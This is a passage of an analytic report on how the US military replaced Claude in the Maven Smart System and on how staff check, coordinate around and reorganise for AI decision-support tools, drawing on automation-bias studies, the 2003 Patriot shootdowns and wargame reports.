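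Engineers first need a list of everything that depends on the old model. This includes saved instructions, assistants that staff built for themselves, programs that read the model's output, and contractors' products, which may call the model without the buyer knowing. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) describes a memo, obtained by Breaking Defense, in which the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September. The contractors' lists of these products aren't public.

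The list should also include programmers' tools. CSIS thinks the government may have used Anthropic's coding tool on Maven's software, though no official has confirmed this. If so, the code will still work without the tool, but the programmers will need another way to maintain it.

The force should then run both models on the same work. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 State Department cables and decides whether each one affects US Transportation Command, and the old and new models each get 50 wrong. If their errors are independent, the models will disagree on about 95 cables, and staff who read only those will miss just the two or three that both models got wrong. If the models share 25 of their errors, they will disagree on only 50 cables, and the staff will miss 25 mistakes. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of the cables on which the models agree.

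The Pentagon had time for such a comparison during the six-month phase-out, since Claude was still running when officials tested other models in June. Nobody has said publicly whether officials gave Claude and the other models the same questions.

The next step is to adapt the instructions and links to the new model. For example, a program may rely on every summary beginning with a date, and stop working when a new model opens with a polite sentence. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models". The magazine itself says the hardest part comes afterwards, in rewiring what people have built around the old one. Both can be right, because redirecting questions to another model takes minutes, but somebody has to check every function that uses the answers. No public account gives the number of functions that Palantir's engineers or military staff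 had to rewrite.

A new language model also requires a full end-to-end test and new security approvals. The Pentagon must have approved the new models for classified networks, but it has published no results from testing them in Maven.

Staff need retraining even if the screen looks the same, because they had learned over months which of Claude's answers to double-check. Kahn expects people to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. She worries that the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, will be slightly higher at first. The people who built the most elaborate functions have the most to relearn. In July a Pentagon team taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, but that training was part of the GenAI.mil programme and didn't cover replacing Claude in Maven.

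The last step is to keep the option of returning to the old model. Normally a force would leave that model installed for some weeks and decide beforehand what would make staff switch back, such as twice the usual number of invented facts. Hegseth's order ruled this out once the phase-out ended, so staff could then fall back only on another new model or on doing the work by hand. No official has publicly described the fallback, although Michael's plan to have several models would provide one.

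Public evidence therefore covers parts of the inventory and shows that some testing took place. It includes almost nothing about rewriting, retraining or switching back. The Pentagon may have done all of these well in secret, but other armed forces can't copy methods that haven't been made public.

### Google's departure in 2018

Maven had lost a leading supplier once before, when Google withdrew in 2018. The project was then about a year old and was not yet a platform that tens of thousands of people used for their daily work.

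In 2018 the supplier left because its staff objected to the work. In 2026 the buyer expelled a supplier that wanted to stay on terms the buyer no longer accepted. This replacement was harder because users had by then built their own functions on the model. Notice and handover terms in contracts need to cover both a supplier leaving and a buyer expelling one.

Google, which once left Maven, has since reversed its position. CSIS lists it among the companies that have agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, so it may now help to replace another supplier. A company's policy on military work can change in either direction within a few years, but a force may use a command system for decades.

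### One model or several

Michael now says that relying on one model was a mistake, and would have been even without a dispute. He gave the example of a supplier falling behind its competitors, which would leave troops with a worse tool than they could have had. Armed forces can also lose a model because of a legal dispute, a security flaw or the supplier's bankruptcy, and this can happen much faster.

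Keeping a second model ready costs money every year, including years when nobody needs it. A force gains from the spare if

p × (T₁ − T₂) × d > c

Here *p* is the chance of suddenly losing the main model in a given year, *T₁* is the number of months needed to replace it from scratch, and *T₂* is the number needed to switch to a prepared spare. The cost of a month without a model is *d*, and the yearly cost of the spare is *c*. If *p* is 10 percent, *T₁* is seven and *T₂* is one, the spare prevents an average of 0.6 months a year without a model. It is then worth having if its yearly cost is less than the cost of about 18 days without a model.

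The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and Anthropic's services stayed available during the phase-out. If the company had switched Claude off on 27 February, staff would have started a war the next day without the language tools they were used to. Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) warned in March that even an orderly replacement could help rivals, because US forces had just gained rare experience of using the tools in real operations. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the change slowed US forces down.

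The main burden of keeping a spare model is likely to be the extra work. Suppose six functions use a language model and each supplier releases a new version every two months. Testers would have to check 36 combinations of function and version a year with one model, and 108 with three. Staff would also have to learn three sets of typical mistakes. A spare that nobody tests or uses may not work when it is needed.

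Keeping two models for the most important functions, and having staff practise doing the rest by hand, looks better than keeping three models for everything. The force could send the second model a small share of real questions every day, which would keep its connections working and show staff how its answers differ from the first model's. The force should also own the instructions and test questions, so that it can try them on any new model.

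A backup model is of little use in a contract dispute if its supplier would object to the same uses, so the supplier's terms need as much attention as the model. According to Scientific American, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, then added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted after OpenAI's staff and the public protested.

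Michael has promised that the Pentagon will never again rely on a single model, but using several models does not reduce its dependence on Palantir, whose software still connects all the models in Maven to their users. That software probably made Claude easier to replace, because most of Maven could stay the same while the model changed.

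## How staff check what the tools produce

A new model makes new mistakes, and the staff who use it are often the last people who can catch them before a commander acts. For example, a logistics officer's planning tool might recommend sending a fuel convoy across a certain bridge. To check this, the officer needs time and access to the engineers' report on the bridge, as well as the tool's summary of it. The officer also needs some knowledge that didn't come from the tool, such as the weight of a loaded fuel truck, and the authority to hold the convoy back without first proving the tool wrong. An officer who lacks any one of these can still approve the recommendation, but can't properly check it.

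### How much time each check gets

Suppose the tools in a headquarters produce 600 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, and five reviewers divide them so that one person checks each. The reviewers have 3,600 minutes in total (5 × 720), or six minutes per recommendation. This assumes that the recommendations arrive evenly and that the reviewers take no breaks and do no other work.

| Change to the assumptions | Time per item |
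|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes |
| Each reviewer loses two hours to breaks and briefings | 5 minutes |
| Half the items arrive within three hours | 3 minutes during those hours |
| Two reviewers check every item separately | 3 minutes |
| 60 difficult items take half an hour each | 3 minutes 20 seconds for each of the others |
| The tools double their output | 3 minutes |

The last change is the most likely, because a tool can increase its output much faster than a headquarters can train reviewers. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the law scholar Shereshevsky (2026) gives the example of a human process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Staff would need more than 180 times as much reviewing time to spend as long on each of the AI system's targets.

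How much a reviewer can check in six minutes also depends on the tool. Comparing the label "truck" with a picture takes seconds. A language model's one-page summary may contain 20 statements, and if finding and reading the source of each takes a minute, a full check takes 20 minutes. In six minutes the reviewer can check six statements and has to trust the other 14.

A headquarters can spend more review time on some items than on others. For example, reviewers could spend three minutes on each of 540 routine items and 33 minutes on each of the 60 whose errors would do the most harm. Staff should choose those 60 by the possible consequences of an error, not by the tool's confidence rating, because a wrong output can have a high rating.

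### Whether people trust machines too much or too little

People who have enough time to check a tool's answer may still not use that time well. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong answers from a machine, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject right ones. Researchers can measure both by giving people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong.

In an early baseline study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten harder ones, with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong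 at random.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little more, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

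*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same test given to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The paper compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

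Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates the aversion. They count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds, which makes roughly 520 trials, close to the 516 in the count. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were right and kept their answer would then be counted as rejecting good advice.

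The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, though its cause is uncertain. They had military training and lessons on AI, but they also took the test three years later than the public, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that training made the difference. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", although that advice was no more likely to be right. This should worry buyers, because a supplier's assurance on the screen could have the same effect.

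Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a more realistic setup in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a working targeting support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike based on the system's information than on a human officer's, especially if many civilians might be harmed. Giving them more detail removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

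A comparison with human advisers shows which source people prefer, but not how many wrong recommendations they would catch, because they might also trust the human officers too much. The comparison can't reproduce an order from a superior either. Israeli officers told Yuval Abraham that they had spent about 20 seconds on a name. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, a careful reviewer could have followed the rules exactly and still approved many mistakes.

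*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in Australia. In it, 81 trainee officers watched short films of a person approaching friendly soldiers and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of an image recognition tool, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference. With so few participants, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The trainees also knew that the labels might be wrong, and they could see what the person was holding.

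*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on a survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and was subject to international oversight.

| Study | What resembles a headquarters | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Time pressure, incomplete information | Untrained public, many of them close to guessing |
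| Kahn and colleagues | Future officers | One simple task that takes seconds |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Military personnel, replica of a real system | No real strike follows an approval |
| Dobos and colleagues | Trainee officers, realistic films | A direct view of the evidence |
| Lushenko | Senior officers | Opinions about imagined systems, with no errors to find |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the Australian trainees could see the evidence and ignored the labels, while members of the public who could hardly do the task relied on advice. A reviewer near the end of a chain sees only what the earlier tools passed on, so even one with years of experience may be closer to the public's position than the trainees'. None of these accounts describes anyone checking a language model's summary or working through several hundred items in a shift.

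Long shifts matter because errors become rare as tools improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the headquarters above, each reviewer sees 120 items a shift. If one in 20 is wrong, the reviewer sees six errors a shift. If one in 500 is wrong, the reviewer sees an error about once every four shifts and may have stopped expecting any. The more accurate tool is still safer overall. Even if reviewers catch only 20 percent of its errors, compared with 80 percent of the other tool's, the headquarters as a whole misses about one error a shift instead of six.

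Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good recommendations. If 30 of the 600 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 18 of them but also reject 5 percent of the 570 sound ones, they lose about 29 good recommendations. That is worthwhile if a wrong approval could kill someone and a wrong refusal causes only a short delay, but it may not be for routine deliveries of spare parts. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, so adding a reviewer won't improve every step.

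### When several tools advise the same officer

Each tool adds its own screen, symbols and alerts. One may show its confidence as 0.9, another as "high" and another as a green bar, and the officer has to remember what each has meant in practice. If six tools each raise ten alerts an hour, the officer gets one a minute. Each supplier has reason to set its tool to alert easily, since users blame a tool for the dangers it misses, but no supplier is responsible for the total number of alerts. An officer who dismisses 50 harmless alerts in a row will probably dismiss the next one faster.

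When two tools give conflicting advice, the officer has to spend time resolving it, but also learns what to check. If the route tool recommends a bridge that the image tool marks as damaged, at least one of them is wrong, and a phone call to the engineers may settle it. An officer without time for the call will be tempted to follow the more familiar tool, or the answer that lets the convoy leave.

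Agreement between tools can be more dangerous than disagreement, partly because the tools may share errors and partly because everyone may assume that somebody else has looked. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may check less if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". If two reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors independently, together they miss only 4 percent. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only half, together they miss 25 percent, more than the 20 percent that one careful reviewer would miss alone. Anyone who marks an item "checked" should therefore record their name and what they checked it against. If the note says "Position compared with Tuesday's satellite picture", the next officer knows that nobody has checked the building's use.

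A merged display combines several screens into one, with a single set of symbols and one alert for each event. This saves time and prevents staff from counting the same truck twice. But it can also hide disagreements between sources, because the software has to resolve them before it draws the map. If three sources list a bridge as open and one lists it as damaged, the display may show it as open, even if the three reports are older than the damage, and the officer won't know that the sources disagreed.

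A merged display is the better starting point for a busy headquarters, as long as it shows disagreements that could change the decision. A convoy planner needs to know if two tools place a truck on opposite sides of a river, but not if they place it 50 metres apart on the same road. Staff should be able to open the original reports with one click.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In another incident, a battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot engagements, which matches two of the eleven objects shot down.

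The crews were there partly to prevent such mistakes, but the Army had prepared them for a different war. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the Army expected heavy missile attacks, in which the system would have to respond too fast for people to examine every decision, so crews had to trust the automation. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled the batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and as a result "some skills necessary to maintain situational awareness have atrophied".

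An officer who doubted the system also had little to check it against. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel found that the equipment for telling friend from enemy had performed poorly and that the force couldn't combine the Patriot radar's data with that of other sensors. The panel thought the system had too much autonomy and wanted crews to play a larger part in choosing targets. That would have helped only if crews also got better information, because even a crew with full authority could have made the same mistake if its only source was faulty.

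Sources disagree about how much the crews were to blame. The research institute CNAS (2017) describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) treats the shootings as an example of flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. The panel's comments partly support Ding. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

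A planning staff usually has hours to check a tool's output, while a Patriot crew had only moments, so the staff has a better chance of catching an error. But it can make the same training mistake by practising with a tool on one kind of operation and then using it on another. Distrust of a tool can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's correct identification of the aircraft. The crew was under extreme stress at the time. Ding includes this accident, too, among the cases of flawed software.

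### Whether planners still understand the plan

Staff have to judge the output of course-of-action generators differently, because a plan has no label that they can compare with a picture. A tired staff may settle on the first plan that works, whereas a generator can offer ten and redo them all when a road closes. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, expects such tools to speed up planning and lighten the mental load on staff. The DASH trials support the expectation of faster planning. But ten options are worth much less if nine use the same road, since one blocked junction would defeat all nine.

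Generators also have to rank their plans by something they can count. Gallitelli compares this with the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and a later survey found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered it an effective measure. A generator that ranks plans by speed and expected losses can likewise leave out an exhausted battalion's morale, because no database records it, even if the battalion's commander knows about it.

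A precise score, such as a "73 percent chance of success", can make a prediction seem more reliable than it is. Weather forecasters can compare their predictions with the weather every day, but few models of battle have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics, according to research cited in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024). The paper advises commanders to be much more sceptical of predictions of human behaviour than of, say, a calculation of where a missile will land.

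A longer-term worry is that staff will lose the understanding they used to gain by planning. An officer who has spent a day working out a supply route knows why the staff rejected the northern road and what would make it usable, so they can adapt the plan if a bridge falls while the network is down. An officer who picked a plan from a tool's list may not know these things, and would then have to wait until the tool is available again.

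Gallitelli draws a related lesson from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that theory should educate a commander's judgement, not replace it with a formula. Dobos and colleagues describe a similar fear that people who seldom make moral decisions will become worse at them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to studies in which people who left more of their thinking to AI scored lower on critical thinking. That is only a correlation, and weaker thinkers may use AI more. None of this work compares a planning staff before and after it began to use a generator. The Patriot crews are closer to direct evidence, since their skills faded over 12 years of training that left them out.

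The main counterargument is that much of planning is clerical work, and staff who no longer have to do it have more time to think. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect this in air planning but haven't measured it. Leaders may instead respond to a faster tool by cutting staff.

A small staff cut can cancel out the time a tool saves. Suppose ten planners each spend three hours of a 12-hour shift on clerical work, which leaves them 90 hours in total for thinking. A tool that takes over the clerical work raises this to 120 hours. If the commander then reassigns three planners, the other seven have 84 hours, fewer than the ten had without the tool.

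Planners learn from some clerical work. Phoning a squadron for its fuel figures is tedious, but the planner may learn during the call that the figures are a month old. The case for automating clerical work is therefore strongest for tasks such as formatting orders, from which planners learn little. A commander can check whether a staff still understands its plan by turning off the screen and asking why it chose that plan over the next best one, and what would change its mind.

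### Ways to make checking better

Training is the most common proposal, but a little of it may not help. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew a little about AI followed its advice more often than those who knew least. This compares different people, so it doesn't prove that a short course would make anyone more trusting, but it is a reason to test a course before relying on it. A general warning may make staff trust the tools too little. The Australian trainees knew that labels could be wrong, and even the correct labels didn't help them.

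Training staff on a particular tool's mistakes looks more useful. An article in the legal magazine Justice recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally, backed by written procedures. For an image tool, trainers could show reviewers 50 of its real errors from the past month, including the ones it made with high confidence.

There is somewhat better evidence for showing the sources behind a recommendation. Extra detail made the Israeli participants as willing to accept the system's information as a human officer's, though greater acceptance helps only if the recommendation is right. A 2025 review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, favours designs that get users to verify an answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can strengthen misplaced trust. The screen should therefore show the patrol's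 report and the dated picture. A written justification from the same language model is a poor substitute, because the reasons may be fabricated too.

Reviewers could also record their own view before they see the tool's answer. This keeps the tool from shaping their first impression and shows how often they and the tool disagree. The aircraft experiments used this order for everyone, so they can't show whether it helps. People may also cling to an answer once they have written it down. Recording a view first uses up much of the time the tool saves. If forming a view takes 15 minutes, doing so for 60 of the 600 items uses a quarter of the reviewers' time. Headquarters should therefore keep this method for the most serious decisions and a small random sample of the rest.

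Planting errors on purpose takes less work and directly measures how well staff check. Airport security systems add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A headquarters could add ten false recommendations to each shift, two for each reviewer, which would take up less than 2 percent of the reviewing time. After six shifts it would have 60 results. If staff caught 45, their true rate of catching such errors would probably be between 60 and 85 percent. Errors would also be common enough that staff would keep looking for them.

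An error planted to test reviewers could end up in a real order. The software must remove every planted error automatically, whatever the reviewer decides, before another tool or person can use it. A force should prove in exercises that this works before trying it in operations. It should also use the test results to find badly designed screens and impossible workloads. If it uses the results mainly to punish reviewers, they will protect themselves by rejecting everything doubtful.

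Practice without the tools maintains the skills staff need for checking and prepares them for an outage. Once a month, half of a planning staff could produce a supply plan by hand while the other half used the plan generator. Comparing the two plans would show what each group had missed. The exercise takes a day's work, so a headquarters at war may have to do it less often or with a smaller problem. New planners need the practice most, since they may never have made a plan without the tool.

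## Command, coordination and responsibility

A planner who finds a mistake in a recommendation can correct it only if they have the authority. Armed forces decide in advance who has authority over most matters, and a new tool can disrupt this arrangement even if no rule changes.

In mission command, a commander states the aim and lets subordinates choose how to reach it. For example, a brigade commander may tell a battalion to keep a road open until Friday so that civilians can leave, and let the battalion decide where to place its companies. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* quotes the official definition of mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* describes it as a leadership philosophy that depends on trust, shared awareness and an understanding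 of what the commander wants. Forces delegate this way because no headquarters can know enough to make every decision, and a unit that understands the aim can carry on when its radios fail.

Shared data can make delegation easier. A battalion that can see the brigade's fuel stocks and its neighbours' positions can settle matters it once had to ask about. Delaporte (2026) argues in *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* that the language tools in the Maven Smart System can help in this way, because units that understand the situation sooner can act more effectively within the commander's intent. Evidence from Ukraine offers some support. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* finds that drones have moved authority to lower tactical levels there.

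But the same data let a general watch a single company. In Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat*, Major C. Wayne Culbreth, who develops AI decision tools for tactical commanders, compares two officers looking at the same drone video. The brigade commander has a staff of 150 to help interpret it, while the company commander has one tablet and three assistants, who are also busy with supplies, casualties and the radio. If the brigade's staff can type directly into the company commander's device, Culbreth expects them to be tempted to bypass the battalion and give the company detailed instructions.

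Orders may arrive quickly and still be out of date. Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem* describes an order sent to Aleksandr Svechin, who commanded a Russian regiment in August 1915. Headquarters told him to stay forward and protect a neighbouring corps, but the order arrived hours after his regiment had begun to withdraw. The division then sent a reprimand. When Svechin confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of the withdrawal and that headquarters had written the reprimand largely to protect itself in its dealings with another formation. A modern network would have delivered the order in seconds, but the sender would still have needed to know the regiment's condition, including details that a map symbol doesn't show, such as whether a company's leader has slept in the last 48 hours.

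Permissions and habits probably matter more than software quality in determining whether shared data supports or undermines delegation. Culbreth wants permissions to match the level of control the Army has chosen. A brigade could, for instance, watch a company's video but have to send its orders through the battalion, except to prevent an immediate danger such as two friendly units firing at each other. The force could then track the share of orders that skip a level. If that share rises from 2 to 20 percent after a new system arrives, the system has centralised command, even if doctrine still calls for delegation.

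### Whether small automated steps stay small

Many plans for military AI limit the tools to minor tactical steps and leave the large decisions to people. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that armed forces won't be able to keep the two separate.

Small actions can have large political effects. In Belgrade, one officer's wrong estimate of a building's position led to a crisis between the United States and China. Even a supply tool could have a similar effect. If a scheduler moves fuel to a border town early because trucks are available, a neighbouring country that sees the tankers in satellite pictures may conclude that an attack is coming.

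Johnson then argues that people can't keep the machine's predictions separate from their own judgement for long. Tired officers rely on the tool, and their organisations and rivals push them to decide faster. The tool also selects the information they see. Johnson cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system which selects information without disclosing what it left out has power over people's "cognitive intake".

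Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. Perrow distinguished complex systems, whose parts affect each other in unexpected ways, from tightly coupled ones, in which one event quickly sets off the next. Complex systems need decisions from people on the spot, because only they can see what is happening, while tightly coupled systems need central control to stop failures before they spread. A system that is both is therefore hard to run well under either arrangement. Joining separately built AI tools makes a headquarters more complex, because the tools interact in ways no supplier planned, and more tightly coupled, because direct connections remove the delays between them.

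Johnson's last concern is the relationship between junior and senior officers. The US Marine general Charles Krulak used the term "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose choices can have strategic consequences. With AI tools, such a leader must also judge whether the software is reliable. A "tactical general" is a senior officer who uses live data to run small actions from far away. Junior officers under a tactical general get less practice making decisions and may be less willing to object. Johnson gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of incoming US missiles was false.

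Johnson's point is that these tools can influence a decision even when a person has the authority to make it. The usual reply is that the tools only advise, as in a demonstration Delaporte describes, where the software suggests several options and a person makes the final decision. But the suggestions can still limit what that person considers. An officer who picks one of three options has compared those three, but may never have considered waiting until morning.

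Simple arithmetic supports part of Johnson's case even if the tools make no more mistakes than people. Suppose one tactical decision in 10,000 causes a political crisis. A force that makes 50 such decisions a day can expect a crisis about every 200 days. If AI tools let it make 1,000 a day, it can expect one every ten days. To keep crises as rare as before, each decision would have to be 20 times less likely to cause one.

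The rest of the case is weaker. Johnson reasons from theory and history and offers no measurements from headquarters that use AI. Much of the article also relies on the limits of narrow systems in 2022, such as their inability to cope with unprecedented situations. Those limits apply much less to current models. His arguments about the number of decisions and the experience of junior officers don't depend on them.

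The risk also varies from step to step. Formatting an order is unlikely to start a crisis, but moving fuel towards a border might. Before automating a step, a force can ask how an opponent or an ally would interpret the results. It can also list actions that always need approval from the next level of command, such as any large movement within 50 kilometres of a neutral country, even if the tool classifies them as routine.

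### Two headquarters with different facts

Suppose engineers find a crack in a bridge at 10:00 and cut its weight limit from 40 tonnes to 15. The local division's map shows the new limit within minutes, so the division sends its trucks by another road and moves its traffic police there. The corps headquarters above it uses a different supply tool, which copies the bridge records every six hours and last did so at 09:00. At 11:00 the corps sends 30 loaded fuel trucks towards the bridge. Both headquarters acted sensibly on the data they had. At best, the convoy finds the bridge closed and nobody there to redirect it.

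Such differences are normal when systems copy data at intervals. If two headquarters share 500 records, each record changes about once every ten days, and one headquarters refreshes its copy every six hours, then the copy is three hours old on average. At a typical moment, the number of records that differ is

500 × 3 / 240 ≈ 6

where 240 is the number of hours in ten days. Refreshing every five minutes cuts the average to about 0.09, so that most of the time the two copies match. Bad radio links can make this impossible, and staff then need other ways to notice that their data differ.

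Differences between units' procedures contributed to an accident in 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The helicopter crews were using the identification code for flights outside the no-fly zone, because nobody had made sure they knew a different code applied inside it. They were also on a different radio frequency from the fighters, and the fighter pilots' schedule for the day didn't list the helicopters' flight. Scott Snook, an Army officer who later wrote a book about the accident, called the underlying problem "practical drift". Each unit had slowly adapted the common procedures to its own work, and the differences went unnoticed until the units had to rely on each other.

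A few rules would prevent most cases like the bridge:

- Each record has one owner, and only the owner can change it. Others can propose corrections.
- Every order carries the version number of the records it relies on. If the corps plans with version 12 of the bridge record and the division has version 13, the software returns the order before the trucks leave.
- A change that could endanger people goes out at once as a message that each headquarters must acknowledge.
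- Records have an expiry time, after which planners must check them again.
- When two headquarters disagree and can't reach the owner, both act on the more cautious version.

Following these rules takes time, and the last one could stop an urgent convoy because of a mistaken report. A commander should be able to overrule that rule, but should have to do so knowingly. The rules work only if everyone agrees which database is authoritative. The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both MIDB, an established US military database, and MARS, its delayed replacement. While both are in use, two careful planners could look up the same building and find different entries.

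### When one step outruns the others

Headquarters can also become poorly coordinated even when they all have the same data. Suppose a planning tool raises output from 20 plans a day to 60. Intelligence staff can check 40 plans a day, lawyers can review 30, and the supply system can support 25. The headquarters can carry out only 25 properly checked and supplied plans a day, five more than before. The other 35 either wait while their information gets older or go ahead without all the necessary checks, legal review or supplies.

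Intelligence apparently fell behind in this way before the US strike on the school in Minab. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, say the warnings that commanders ignored appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If they are right, the platform showed planners the problem but did not stop the work. A warning like this could instead hold the plan until a named officer writes down why it should proceed. A hurried officer may still write a poor reason, but somebody will have made the decision and others can question it.

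AI can also speed up the checks that slow everyone down. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), US Central Command responded to Minab by tightening its procedures and using AI more to verify intelligence. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This looks like a better use of a fast tool than producing more plans, but it will help only if planners have to wait for the result of the check.

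When lawyers already have a full day's work waiting, planners should stop adding to the queue and help clear it. Factories use the same rule to keep half-finished goods from piling up in front of a slow machine. A commander who follows it has to accept that an expensive planning tool will sometimes sit idle.

### Reorganising the staff first

Much of the delay in a headquarters comes from waiting for scheduled meetings. Suppose an order takes 40 minutes to draft and needs approval at two meetings, each held every 12 hours. The average wait for each meeting is six hours, so the order takes 12 hours and 40 minutes on average. A tool that drafts it in five minutes shortens this by less than 5 percent. Letting the operations officer approve routine orders without the first meeting saves six hours and needs no AI. But if the supply staff use that meeting to raise objections, they will need another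 chance to do so.

In *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026) argue that the US military must change five things together: its people's skills, where decisions are made, how information flows, what it rewards, and how leaders behave. For example, a general who distrusts AI products and demands the same staff work by hand cancels the benefit of any tool. They cite a business survey in which only about a quarter of companies experimenting with AI had gained real value from it. They recommend moving decisions to lower levels and to small mixed teams where the mission allows.

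The evidence that Silver and colleagues give for training is weaker than it looks. They report that trained AI users worked 25 percent faster, and that performance rose by 43 percent among people who were normally below average. These figures come from a 2023 experiment with 758 business consultants, led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which untrained users also gained. On one problem chosen to mislead the model, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it, and those given a short introduction to using it did worse than those given none. A staff therefore needs to learn which tasks suit its tools, and a general course in writing prompts may not teach that.

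Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, propose replacing the present staff system, which has Napoleonic roots, with smaller teams supported by AI agents. They compare three designs and prefer the "Adaptive" one, in which people and agents keep revising a plan together as the situation changes. People would still verify recommendations and take over if the network failed. The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) adds that forces would also need to attack such a staff in cyber exercises to find its weaknesses, and officers would need to learn how agents work and how to build them. The Pentagon's AI office paid for Jensen and Strohmeyer's study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the military, so people with less at stake need to test the proposal.

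Scale AI's Donovan system did poorly in a US Army War College wargame in July 2025, which Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe in *AI Command and Staff*. Its first plan didn't account for limits on resources, and the team using it took half an hour to notice. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." In another exercise, about a Chinese cyberattack, neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that agents don't yet justify a major reorganisation of staffs.

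They call their evidence anecdotal, and Donovan ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current models would probably handle resource limits much better. The team's behaviour is more worrying, because people have even less reason to question a better model.

A force can test a different staff structure without first settling the argument over Napoleonic staffs. One brigade could keep its present staff while a similar one merged its planning, intelligence and supply officers into a single team. Both would use the same tools to plan the same operations, including some with the network switched off. The force should cut staff numbers only after the smaller team has shown that it can manage an outage.

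### Allies

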